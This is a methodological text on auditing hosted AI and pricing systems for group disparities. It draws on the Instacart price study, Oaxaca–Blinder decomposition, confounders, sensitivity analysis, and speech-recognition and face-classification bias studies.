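A 2025 study of Instacart, a service for ordering groceries from existing shops, controlled the timing of requests much more tightly. Instacart had bought Eversight in 2022 for its AI software, which lets retailers experiment with prices. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet, to see whether shoppers were getting different prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025 at three Safeway and two Target stores.

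Volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store in the app, and together filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items. They took screenshots of the prices but did not buy anything. The researchers recruited 437 people and analysed data from 193, after removing submissions with missing screenshots, wrong products or other errors.

Prices change during the day because of sales, stock levels and demand, so two shoppers who look at different times may see different prices. Simultaneous requests for the same items at the same store rule out these causes. The shoppers also selected in-store pick-up or, for Target, entered the store's address, to avoid differences in delivery costs. In one test the volunteers sat in the same conference room, so their locations couldn't explain any price differences, and the results were much the same.

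About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For these items, the highest price averaged 13 percent more than the lowest, and the gap was as large as 23 percent. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7 percent.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. That is the cost of always getting the highest total instead of the lowest. A family that moves between price groups would sometimes pay more and sometimes less.

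### Random experiments that look like discrimination

At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item. About a quarter of the shoppers saw a total of $81.24, while 5 percent saw $86.78. We would expect this pattern if software were sorting customers into groups, but it does not show how the software sorted them.

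Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. Companies run such experiments to learn how much people will pay, and random assignment is the standard method. But a shopper who discovers that a neighbour is paying less can't tell whether the cause is a random experiment or discrimination.

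Chance can also produce a price gap that looks like discrimination against a group. Suppose that ten Black and ten white shoppers request the same eggs, and software shows each of them either $3.99 or $4.79 at random, with equal odds. About one time in four, at least three more shoppers in one group than in the other will see the higher price, and the groups' average prices will differ by at least 24 cents. Checking 20 items instead of one doesn't help much if a single random choice sets a shopper's prices for the whole basket. An auditor should therefore use the number of shoppers as the sample size, rather than the number of prices.

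The researchers tested for group differences. They compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and frequency of Instacart use, then ran regressions that compared shoppers looking at the same item. The differences were small and not statistically significant, which is consistent with Instacart's account but doesn't confirm it. The volunteers were not representative of the US population, and 193 people is a small sample for this purpose. If totals for a $100 basket had a standard deviation of $2.50 and 40 of the shoppers were Black, the comparison would miss a racial gap of 80 cents more often than not.

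Repeating the test on other days with new shoppers would best distinguish the two explanations. Gaps due to random assignment should shrink towards zero as the results accumulate, whereas gaps due to targeting should persist. Even random assignment within each store would not rule out a disparity between places. A company could run more of its price increases in stores that mostly served one community, and comparing shoppers within any one store would show no racial gap.

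Instacart qualified its denial, saying that food brands using its advertising product might use behavioural data when deciding on discounts. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart's pricing technology could use age, sex and household income, but this is not evidence that anyone used them in these tests.

An auditor of a hosted model could run into the same problem. If a provider is trying out two versions of a chatbot on randomly chosen accounts, two testers who send the same question at the same moment may get different answers for reasons unrelated to who they are.

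### After the Instacart study

The study came out in December 2025 and quickly drew the attention of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Vimal (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*, relays a Reuters report that the FTC had sent Instacart a formal demand for information about Eversight. The agency said it was "disturbed" by the reports but would not confirm an investigation, according to TechSpot. That same month, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million to settle a separate FTC case over its claims of "free delivery".

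Instacart said on December 22 that it was ending the programme, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test different promotions and discounts on customers.

The inquiries have since widened to other companies. In March the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft and two travel companies about their use of personal data in pricing. In August the FTC proposed a policy under which a company could break the law by not disclosing that it uses personal data to set a price, when customers would not expect this.

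In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Lyft, to explain how they set prices. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that a price difference alone doesn't show that a company used someone's personal data. The FTC asked for the inputs, tools and procedures behind the prices, information that volunteers could not get from screenshots.

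## What a gap between groups can mean

In the example of two city districts, Black riders waited longer on average only because more of them lived in the district with longer waits. Similarly, if one group sends a chatbot more of the requests it handles badly, that group's average result will be worse even if the model gives everyone the same answer to the same question. The averages alone don't show whether this has happened or the model serves one group worse on every kind of question. An auditor who has recorded what people asked can separate the two with some algebra.

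### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose the auditor sorts requests into types, such as easy and hard questions. Let f(x, A) be group A's average outcome on requests of type x, such as the share of correct answers, and let P(x|A) be the share of A's requests that are of that type. A's overall average is the sum of P(x|A) f(x, A) over all types, and B's average works the same way, so:

gap = Σ P(x|A) f(x, A) − Σ P(x|B) f(x, B)

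Now imagine users who send B's mix of requests but get A's results. Their average would be Σ P(x|B) f(x, A). Subtracting this quantity from the gap and adding it back changes nothing, but it lets us regroup the terms:

gap = Σ P(x|B) [f(x, A) − f(x, B)] + Σ f(x, A) [P(x|A) − P(x|B)]

The first sum is the difference in results on the same type of request. The second is the composition effect, which arises because the groups send different requests. Economists call this split the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and often use it to study wage gaps. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls the first sum the "structure effect".

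Two invented examples show what the split can reveal:

| | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Share of questions that are easy | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, group A | 95% | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| Example 1, group B | 95% | 60% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Example 2, group A | 95% | 60% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Example 2, group B | 90% | 55% | 80% | 83% |

In the first example, the model is equally accurate for both groups on each type of question, so the first sum is zero. The whole 10.5-point gap is a composition effect (95 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.3 = 10.5).

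In the second, the model serves B worse on both types, but B has the higher average because it asks more easy questions. The first sum is 5 points in A's favour and the composition effect is 10.5 points in B's favour, which leaves B ahead by 5.5. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor who saw only the averages would conclude that the model favoured B. If about 64 percent of B's questions were easy, instead of 80 percent, the two effects would cancel and the auditor would see no gap.

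The split also depends on which group the auditor takes as the reference. The formula above uses A's results to value the difference in requests, but B's results would work equally well. In the second example, the choice makes no difference because both groups score 35 points lower on hard questions. But suppose a model gets 90 percent of A's cooking questions and 70 percent of A's tax questions right, while for B the figures are 70 and 80. Cooking makes up 80 percent of A's questions and 50 percent of B's, so the averages are 86 and 75. Using A's results, the composition effect accounts for 6 of the 11 points. Using B's, it is −3, meaning that B's mix of questions narrowed the gap.

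In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals by comparing deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of data on intensive-care patients. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with an ordinary linear regression, and in 76 with the most complex model they tried. Most of the reversals were not statistically significant, but enough were that Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions.

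### Choosing the types

If there are only a few types, an auditor can compare them one by one. If there are many, some will contain hardly any requests, and the auditor will need to use a regression. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) compares every combination of occupation, industry and seniority one by one, then uses a regression to find which characteristics account for the composition effect.

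Deciding how narrowly to define a type is harder. If each type is one exact text and the model receives only that text, both groups get the same answers apart from chance, so the first sum is zero by construction. With a broad type such as "questions about rent", the first sum may be large because the groups phrase their questions differently. The algebra doesn't determine whether phrasing belongs to the request or to the group, so the auditor has to decide.

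The comparison also needs some overlap between the groups' inputs. If everyone in B writes in Somali and nobody in A does, there is no f(x, A) for Somali requests. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues study a method that reweights all users to match one group's inputs, then compares the results with that group's own. When the groups' inputs barely overlap, almost all the weight falls on that group's members, so the method compares the group with itself and finds no gap.

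Auditors who write their own requests instead of collecting real ones face a related problem, because the gap they measure depends on the mix of requests they choose. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000, then measured its gap between the sexes using people from other states. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were off by 0.13 on average.

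### Confounders in the use of a hosted model

Topic is the easiest confounder to see. Students may ask a chatbot about algebra while older users ask about pensions. The recorded text usually shows the topic, so the auditor can compare answers within topics. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) used similar records from the search engine Bing in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*. Older users seemed more satisfied than younger ones, but they also searched more often for particular websites, which is usually an easy task. Most of the difference disappeared when the team compared people who had typed the same query, seen the same results page and ended on the same link. Only 1.2 million of 32 million page views met these conditions, mostly for popular queries.

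Difficulty and purpose are harder to infer from the text. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old may both type "how much should I save for retirement?" and need different answers. Mehrotra and colleagues used the final click as a clue to what people wanted, but a chatbot conversation often has no equivalent. They also warned that behaviour is a biased measure of satisfaction. If older people read more slowly, a long visit to a page may reflect their age more than the page's usefulness. An auditor who treats a long chatbot conversation as a sign of a satisfied user risks the same mistake.

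An auditor can fully observe language and writing style in the text. One tenant might ask about a deposit in a clear paragraph that gives the state and the date of the lease, while another might ask in six misspelled words. The second tenant will probably get a vaguer answer. The auditor can adjust for length, spelling and language, but this may be a mistake if the model should be able to process both messages correctly.

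Account tier and settings do not appear in the text of a request. If a provider gives subscribers a larger model and more of group A's members subscribe, group A will get better answers to identical questions. Auditors who collect conversations from volunteers can ask which plan they had, whether web search was on and what standing instructions they had saved, then compare people with the same plan and settings. They cannot adjust for provider choices that they cannot see, such as sending some requests to a cheaper model.

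Stored history causes a similar problem. If a service has stored the fact that a user is a nurse, it may answer her question about drug doses in more technical detail than it would for a stranger. An auditor who sees only the latest request can't tell that her job affected the answer. A volunteer's full history would help, but the auditor still wouldn't know which parts the service had passed to the model. History may also reveal the user's group, for instance if she once mentioned being a Muslim woman. If the model answers differently because it has this information, the difference is not confounding and may be what the auditor is looking for.

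A gap can arise because groups are active at different hours, if the provider gives shorter answers or uses a smaller model when its servers are busy. Timestamps let the auditor compare requests from the same hour, which also guards against changes of model version. The auditor still can't know the server load at a given moment unless the provider reveals it.

The gap also depends on who chooses to use a service and who stays. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of group A's questions correctly. In group B, it answers 90 percent correctly for the half who write in standard English and 60 percent for the half who write in a dialect. B's average is 75 percent, 15 points below A's. If two-thirds of the dialect writers stop using the chatbot, B's average rises to 82.5 percent and the gap halves, even though nobody is getting better answers.

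Recorded requests alone can't correct this, because they no longer include the people who left. An auditor who knew the original mix of users could give the remaining dialect writers more weight, but that assumes they are typical of those who quit. The people who got the worst answers probably quit first. Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about predictive models. If entry into the data depends only on recorded characteristics, a model that predicts well for each group in the data will also do so in the full population. If entry also depends on the outcome, the model can be wrong in ways the data don't show.

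### Guessing the group from a name and an address

Auditors who don't know users' race sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the user's surname and updates that estimate using where the user lives.

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. A user with that surname lives in a neighbourhood home to 2 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The odds that the user is Black are then 40 × 2 to 60 × 1, or 80 to 60, a probability of about 57 percent. This calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

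Treating everyone above 50 percent as Black would put 43 percent of those users in the wrong group. If such errors are purely random, they shrink the measured gap. For example, take two groups of equal size, with a model that is right 85 percent of the time for A and 75 percent for B. If the auditor puts a fifth of each group in the other, the measured averages are 83 and 77 percent, a gap of six points instead of ten. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this.

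Non-random errors are worse because they can create or enlarge a gap. The method assigns the highest probability of being Black to Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are also poorer, and poorer users have cheaper subscriptions, the people the auditor labels Black will have worse results than Black users in general. Request records can't correct this, so the auditor needs a sample of users who have stated their race to find out whom the method mislabels.

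Asking people has drawbacks too. New York City's rules for audits of hiring software forbid inferred data on race and sex, as Cen and Alur point out, so the analysis leaves out applicants who did not state theirs. Mehrotra and colleagues had users' self-reported age and gender, but discarded anyone whose search history suggested a different answer. That would remove people who had lied about their age, but also honest users with unusual interests for their group, making the remaining groups look more different than they are.

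### From areas to individuals

Sometimes an auditor has no information about individuals and can only compare areas, as in the studies of Uber. A pattern across areas may not hold for the people in them. Suppose a city has two equally large halves:

| | Share of users in group B | Correct for A | Correct for B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 85% | 90% | 86% |
| South | 80% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

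An auditor who sees only the first and last columns of figures will find that accuracy falls 17 points as B's share rises 60 points. Extending that trend from an area with no B users to one with only B users puts B 28 points behind A. The real gap across the city is 7 points, since A averages 81 percent and B averages 74, although B is 5 points ahead within each half of the city.

The area figures do limit what B's accuracy could be. In the south, overall accuracy is 69 percent and A's must lie between 0 and 100, so B's must lie between 61 and 86. In the north, B is such a small minority that its accuracy could be anything from 30 to 100 percent. Across the city, B's average could therefore be anywhere from 55 to 89 percent. The limits are much tighter in segregated cities, where nearly everyone in an area belongs to one group.

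The Washington analysis avoided part of this problem because Uber gave quotes for a place rather than a person. It still relied on the assumption that the residents of a neighbourhood resembled the people who requested cars there.

### Adjusting away the harm

An auditor who adjusts for every recorded factor to rule out confounders can hide the disparity that the audit was meant to find. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this included-variable bias, as opposed to omitted-variable bias, the familiar mistake of leaving out a relevant factor.

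Their first example, from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, is Duke Power's requirement for a high-school diploma. The company used this rule to exclude Black workers, so a regression that compared Black and white workers with the same schooling would have hidden some or all of the harm. Jung and colleagues make the same point about redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Comparing applicants from the same neighbourhood would show no discrimination, even where lenders had chosen which neighbourhoods to refuse because of who lived there.

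Jung and colleagues then measured the problem in records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. A regression that adjusted for everything on the officers' forms reduced the ratio to 1.2.

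Some of the recorded factors had little to do with finding weapons, the purpose of a frisk. For example, officers often recorded "furtive movements", which correlated with race but poorly predicted who was armed. So Jung and colleagues used all the recorded information to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, and adjusted only for that. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed. This disparity is larger than the raw figure because the white people officers stopped were more often carrying weapons.

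They also built an artificial dataset in which simulated officers ignored race when deciding whom to frisk. The regression with every control correctly found no disparate treatment. But minority pedestrians had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of being frisked at the same level of risk, because the officers relied on factors that were more common among these pedestrians and didn't predict weapons. An auditor who ran only the regression with every control would have missed a large disparate impact.

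Adjusting for writing style raises the same issue for a hosted model. Suppose a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect used mostly by one racial group. If the auditor compares dialect writers only with each other, the racial gap may vanish, even though the group still gets worse advice because of the dialect. Adjusting for question difficulty is just as risky if the auditor estimates difficulty from the model's mistakes. Questions in Yoruba will then count as hard because the model is bad at Yoruba, and the adjustment will hide the failure. It would be better to have people who know the subject and the language rate the difficulty.

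Pfohl and colleagues warn more generally that a predictive model which ignores group membership can fit one group's inputs badly, perhaps because its developers had little data on that group. Adjusting for those inputs can still make the groups look equal, as it would if the model were as accurate as possible for both.

The approach of Jung and colleagues suggests controlling only for factors that ought to affect the outcome, rather than for every factor that does. This rule is easiest to follow when there is a clear goal to measure against, as with weapons. For a hosted model that screens job applicants, auditors could in principle measure against how well each applicant would do the job. Open-ended conversation often has no agreed equivalent, so two sensible auditors may choose different controls. They can at least report the gap with and without each disputed control.

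### When different requests are the problem

A gap caused by the composition effect can still be a disparate impact. In the first example, B's accuracy was 10.5 points lower only because it asked more hard questions. Suppose those questions were about disability benefits, and the model did badly on them because its developer had gathered little material on the subject. The model would treat everyone alike and still leave B worse off. Raising accuracy on hard questions from 60 to 80 percent would cut the gap to 4.5 points, and the model would still treat both groups alike.

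Whether the provider is to blame depends on why group B's questions are hard. If B consists of mathematicians who ask about unsolved problems, their low score isn't evidence that the provider neglected them. The auditor should ask whether the provider could have produced better answers with reasonable effort. Testing other models on the same questions may help answer this.

The difference in requests may also result from earlier discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, distinguish direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats otherwise identical people differently, from systemic discrimination, which works through characteristics that other people's discrimination has already shaped. In one experiment, they gave fictitious job applicants male or female names and had a language model write recommendation letters from their résumés. They then showed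 the applications to hiring managers, whose hypothetical wage offers were 21 percent higher for applicants with male names and the letters written for them than for applicants with female names and theirs. When both groups had the same letters, the difference was no longer significant.

An auditor of the hiring managers who adjusted for the letters would correctly report that those managers did not discriminate, but the women would still be worse off. In another experiment, on applications to car-industry employers, Bohren and colleagues found that looking only at direct discrimination would have missed about half of the total racial disadvantage applicants faced in a second round of hiring.

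### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Even after an auditor adjusts for every suitable factor in the records, unrecorded factors could still affect the result. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn it. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's version uses a number called gamma (Γ). If two people look alike in the records and only one smokes, a Γ of 1 means each was equally likely to be the smoker, while a Γ of 2 means some hidden factor could have made the odds as high as 2 to 1 for one of them. In general, each person's probability of being the smoker lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

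A lecture from the University of Wisconsin–Madison applies this to a study of 36,975 pairs, each made up of a smoker and a similar non-smoker. In 122 pairs exactly one of the two had lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and Γ were 1, the 122 cases should split like coin tosses, and 110 or more on one side would be all but impossible. If a hidden factor also influenced who smoked, the coin could be biased, and the largest possible p-value, the probability of so lopsided a split, would be:

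P(Binomial(122, Γ/(1 + Γ)) ≥ 110)

This is 0.002 when Γ is 4, 0.023 when it is 5 and 0.052 when it is 5.5. By the usual threshold of 0.05, a hidden factor could explain the result only if it made one member of a pair about 5.5 times as likely as the other to be the smoker. The lecture also expresses Γ in terms of the confounder's effects on smoking and on cancer. A Γ of 5 corresponds to a gene that multiplies the odds of both by 9.9, and the result would still be significant if such a gene existed. In the lecture's example on whether military service makes people smoke more, a Γ of about 1.4 is enough to explain the result.

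Suppose an auditor matches 1,000 pairs of chatbot requests, one from group A and one from group B, on topic, hour and account tier. In 900 pairs, the answers are both right or both wrong. In the other 100, the user from B gets the wrong answer 65 times and the user from A 35 times. The p-value is about 0.002 when Γ is 1, but it rises above 0.05 when Γ is just under 1.3. A hidden factor that roughly doubled both the odds of belonging to B and the odds of a wrong answer could explain the result. Stored history might well have effects that strong, so the auditor should not claim much from these pairs.

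Gamma describes a worst case, in which the hidden factor biases every pair as much as it can in the same direction. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) proposes an average-case version, because possible severe bias in just a few pairs can make a study look fragile. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) extends the worst-case calculation from a p-value to a range for the size of the effect.

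An auditor still needs some idea of how strong a hidden factor is likely to be. Jung and colleagues faced this problem because police officers may have noticed things that they didn't record. To set a benchmark, they deleted 20 recorded factors from their artificial dataset, where they knew the true answer. When they allowed for a hidden factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon, the resulting range easily included the true answer. They then made the same allowance in the real data, and minority pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians at equal risk. An auditor of a hosted model could likewise leave out a factor such as account tier and see how far the gap moves, although a factor that only the provider can see may be stronger than any recorded factor.

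## Real inputs collected from each group: speech, faces and AI-text detectors

Speech recognition is easier to audit than conversation because every request has a correct answer: the words the speaker said. An auditor can send recordings of real people to a hosted model, compare its transcripts with those made by human experts, and count the mistakes for each group. Researchers have done the same with photographs and essays. Because nobody produced this material for the audit, one group's recordings may be noisier or its essays longer for reasons unrelated to the group.

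The usual measure for speech is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If someone says "please call my sister today" and the software transcribes this as "please call my system", it has substituted one word and dropped another, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40 percent.

When the correct answers are known, an auditor can score the system's output for each input, even if no two people submitted the same thing. The Uber data couldn't show how long a wait should have been, since seven minutes may be good service in a remote area and poor service downtown. Chatbot replies are even harder to compare, because someone must first judge how good each one is. Known answers also make it clearer which group is worse off. Riders in Washington's whiter tracts had shorter waits but more surge pricing, whereas a wrong transcript rarely helps anyone.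 However, even with known answers, one group's inputs may be more difficult than another's.

### Five speech recognition services

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded to study regional speech. The 73 Black speakers came from Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The team cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and selected 2,141 from each group, so that the two sets were similar in speakers' age and sex and in clip length.

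The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with error rates of 27 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, at 45 and 23 percent. If transcripts with error rates above 50 percent are considered useless, 23 percent of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6 percent of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41 percent, compared with 30 percent for Black women, 21 percent for white men and 17 percent for white women.

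These figures come from thousands of clips but only 115 people, and results tend to be similar across clips from the same person. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends averaging each speaker's results before comparing groups. It gives a typical standard deviation between speakers of about 15 percentage points. With that much variation, the 16-point gap would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

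### Accent or wording

The two groups said different things, so part of the gap would be a composition effect if Black speakers used more words or grammar that the software handled badly. Koenecke and colleagues first checked vocabulary and found that, for both groups, 98 to 99 percent of the words spoken appeared somewhere in each service's transcripts, so missing vocabulary couldn't explain much of the gap.

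Grammar was harder to check. Speech recognisers of the time generally combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates which word is likely to come next. The companies' language models were not public, so the team used three that were, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that could plausibly come next. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' clips and 55 for the white speakers', so the Black speakers' words were slightly easier to predict. Some features of African American English did raise perplexity, which was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers in the sample also used a smaller range of words, which makes speech more predictable.

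The team then looked for phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both happened to say, such as "and my mother was a". They found 206 matched phrases of five to eight words.

| Word error rate | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All clips, average of five services | 35% | 19% |
| Identical phrases, Apple | 28% | 12% |
| Identical phrases, IBM | 21% | 10% |
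| Identical phrases, Google | 17% | 11% |
| Identical phrases, Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Identical phrases, Microsoft | 13% | 7% |
| Identical phrases, average | 19% | 10% |

Because the words are the same, differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain the remaining gap. It must come from differences in pronunciation, rhythm or recording quality. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were the main cause, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

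The error rate for Black speakers is still about twice as high, but the gap has shrunk from 16 percentage points to 10. The matched phrases are short and made of common words, and both groups' error rates were roughly half as high on them, so the 6-point drop shouldn't all be attributed to wording. The comparison also uses only around 1 percent of the words in the full sample.

### Tape recorders and home towns

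Recording equipment can differ between speakers even when their words are identical. Linguists recorded the Princeville interviews on cassette in 2004 and those at the other four sites digitally between 2014 and 2017. Princeville also had the highest median error rate, at 38 percent.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested how much recording quality affected error rates. They ran Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable speech recogniser, on the linguists' recordings from Princeville and on 316 utterances from a documentary in which a professional crew had interviewed Black residents of the town. Whisper's error rate was 56 percent on the linguists' recordings and 29 percent on the film. Recording quality may not explain the whole difference, since the film may have featured clearer speakers or its editors may have cut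 unclear passages.

Tape recording can't explain the whole racial gap, however. More than half the Black speakers in the 2020 study lived in Washington, where the recordings were digital and the median error rate was 31 percent, compared with 18 percent in Sacramento and 15 percent in Humboldt County. In Rochester it was only 20 percent. When a linguist counted features of African American English in a sample of clips, they were most common in Princeville, then Washington, then Rochester, the same order as the error rates. Princeville had both the most dialect features and the worst recordings, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the errors.

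Koenecke and colleagues also acknowledged that their white speakers all came from California and their Black speakers from the East, and called for a comparison within one region. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, made one in the Pacific Northwest. Their speakers all read words from the same list in the sentence "write ___ today". The results, from 2022 versions of four services, were mixed:

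| Service | African American speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 24% | 14% |
| Google | 26% | 16% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% |

The average gap was 5 points, and IBM's service had no gap, but each group had only four speakers. Herron and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group, and by the same formula a 5-point gap would take about 140. Recording more words from each speaker helps only to a limited extent, because it doesn't reduce the differences between speakers. The study therefore supports the existence of a gap within one region, but it is too small to estimate the gap's size well.

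### Who else is in the group

Groups can also contain different mixes of people. Herron and colleagues examined Fair-Speech, a collection of spoken commands from 593 paid speakers. In the raw figures, men's error rate was about twice women's, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than both younger and older speakers. Neither result was very plausible, because voices barely change in middle age and other studies had found much smaller differences between the sexes.

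The men in Fair-Speech were also far more likely than the women to be African American. When Herron and colleagues compared speakers who were alike in every other recorded attribute, the overall differences by age and sex disappeared, so the raw figures would have misled an auditor about the effect of sex. The gap between Black and white speakers persisted in all three models they tested.

Results for sex also differ between studies of hosted models. *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation of models that process audio, found no clear difference between men and women for most of OpenAI's models on audiobook recordings, while several of Google's Gemini models made fewer errors for men. These tests treated about 2,000 clips as independent even though one reader can supply many of them, so they probably overstate the certainty of small differences.

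### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still make more errors for Black speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine models, and Black speakers had the highest error rate in every one. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports error rates of 36 percent for Black speakers and 23 percent for white speakers on Fair-Speech, using a system built on a small version of Whisper. Neither result shows how the five companies' current services perform. Koenecke and colleagues published their data and code, so an outsider could repeat their test. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures, reports that the five companies did not disclose the 2020 gap before or after the study.

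The record is longer for foreign and regional accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 models released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In one set, every speaker reads the same paragraph (beginning "Please call Stella"), so the auditor doesn't have to search for phrases that two people happened to share. The drawback is that people read aloud differently from how they talk.

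In each set, the team compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the British Isles set, the gap had begun to grow again by the latest releases. Choosing the worst of as many as 22 accents exaggerates the typical gap, because which accent does worst depends partly on chance. This selection affects the trend less, because the team kept the same two accents for all 16 models. Most of these models are downloadable, but Google's Chirp 3 is hosted.

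*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports a black-box audit of how often two recent hosted voice models answered spoken questions correctly. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 got 93.8 percent right for General American accents and 88.1 percent for Mandarin accents. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live got 94.6 and 89.8 percent. The gaps are about 5 percentage points, which for OpenAI's model means that the error rate nearly doubles, from 6.2 to 11.9 percent. A model can become much more accurate for everyone while one group still gets twice as many errors as another.

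Transcription errors can also affect later decisions. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors talk to their students. Black tutors' talk scored higher than white tutors' when the software used human transcripts, but that advantage was no longer evident when it used automatic ones. An auditor who compared only the final ratings might have found no gap and concluded that the system was fair.

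### Photographs of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) applied the same design to faces in *Gender Shades*. In 2017 they tested three hosted services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled the person in a photograph as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 percent of one existing collection of test faces and 86 percent of another, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker.

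Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 percent, but the errors were very unevenly distributed:

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, all countries | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++, all countries | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM, all countries | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft, South Africa | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
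| Face++, South Africa | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM, South Africa | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Picture quality was a confounder. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses, and nearly all the Europeans had lighter skin. South Africa's parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits and members with a wide range of skin types, so the researchers repeated the comparison there and found the same pattern. Like the use of identical phrases, this restriction removes one rival explanation but leaves a smaller sample, which included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

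Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that skin colour might not be the only cause. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. To isolate the effect of skin colour, an auditor would have to change only the skin colour in a photograph. The "correct" answers were also partly a judgement, since the researchers inferred each member's gender from names, titles and appearance.

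Even when the correct answers are known, the auditor must decide how to compare accuracy across groups. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, suggest that a service could be tested on a standard set of faces and pass if its accuracy for a group is more than 60 percent of its accuracy for everyone else. IBM's 2017 service would have passed, because it correctly classified about 65 percent of darker-skinned women and about 94 percent of everyone else, a ratio of 0.69. Yet its error rate for those women was nearly six times as high as for everyone else. An auditor who knows the correct answers can calculate both the accuracy ratio and the error ratio, and should report both.

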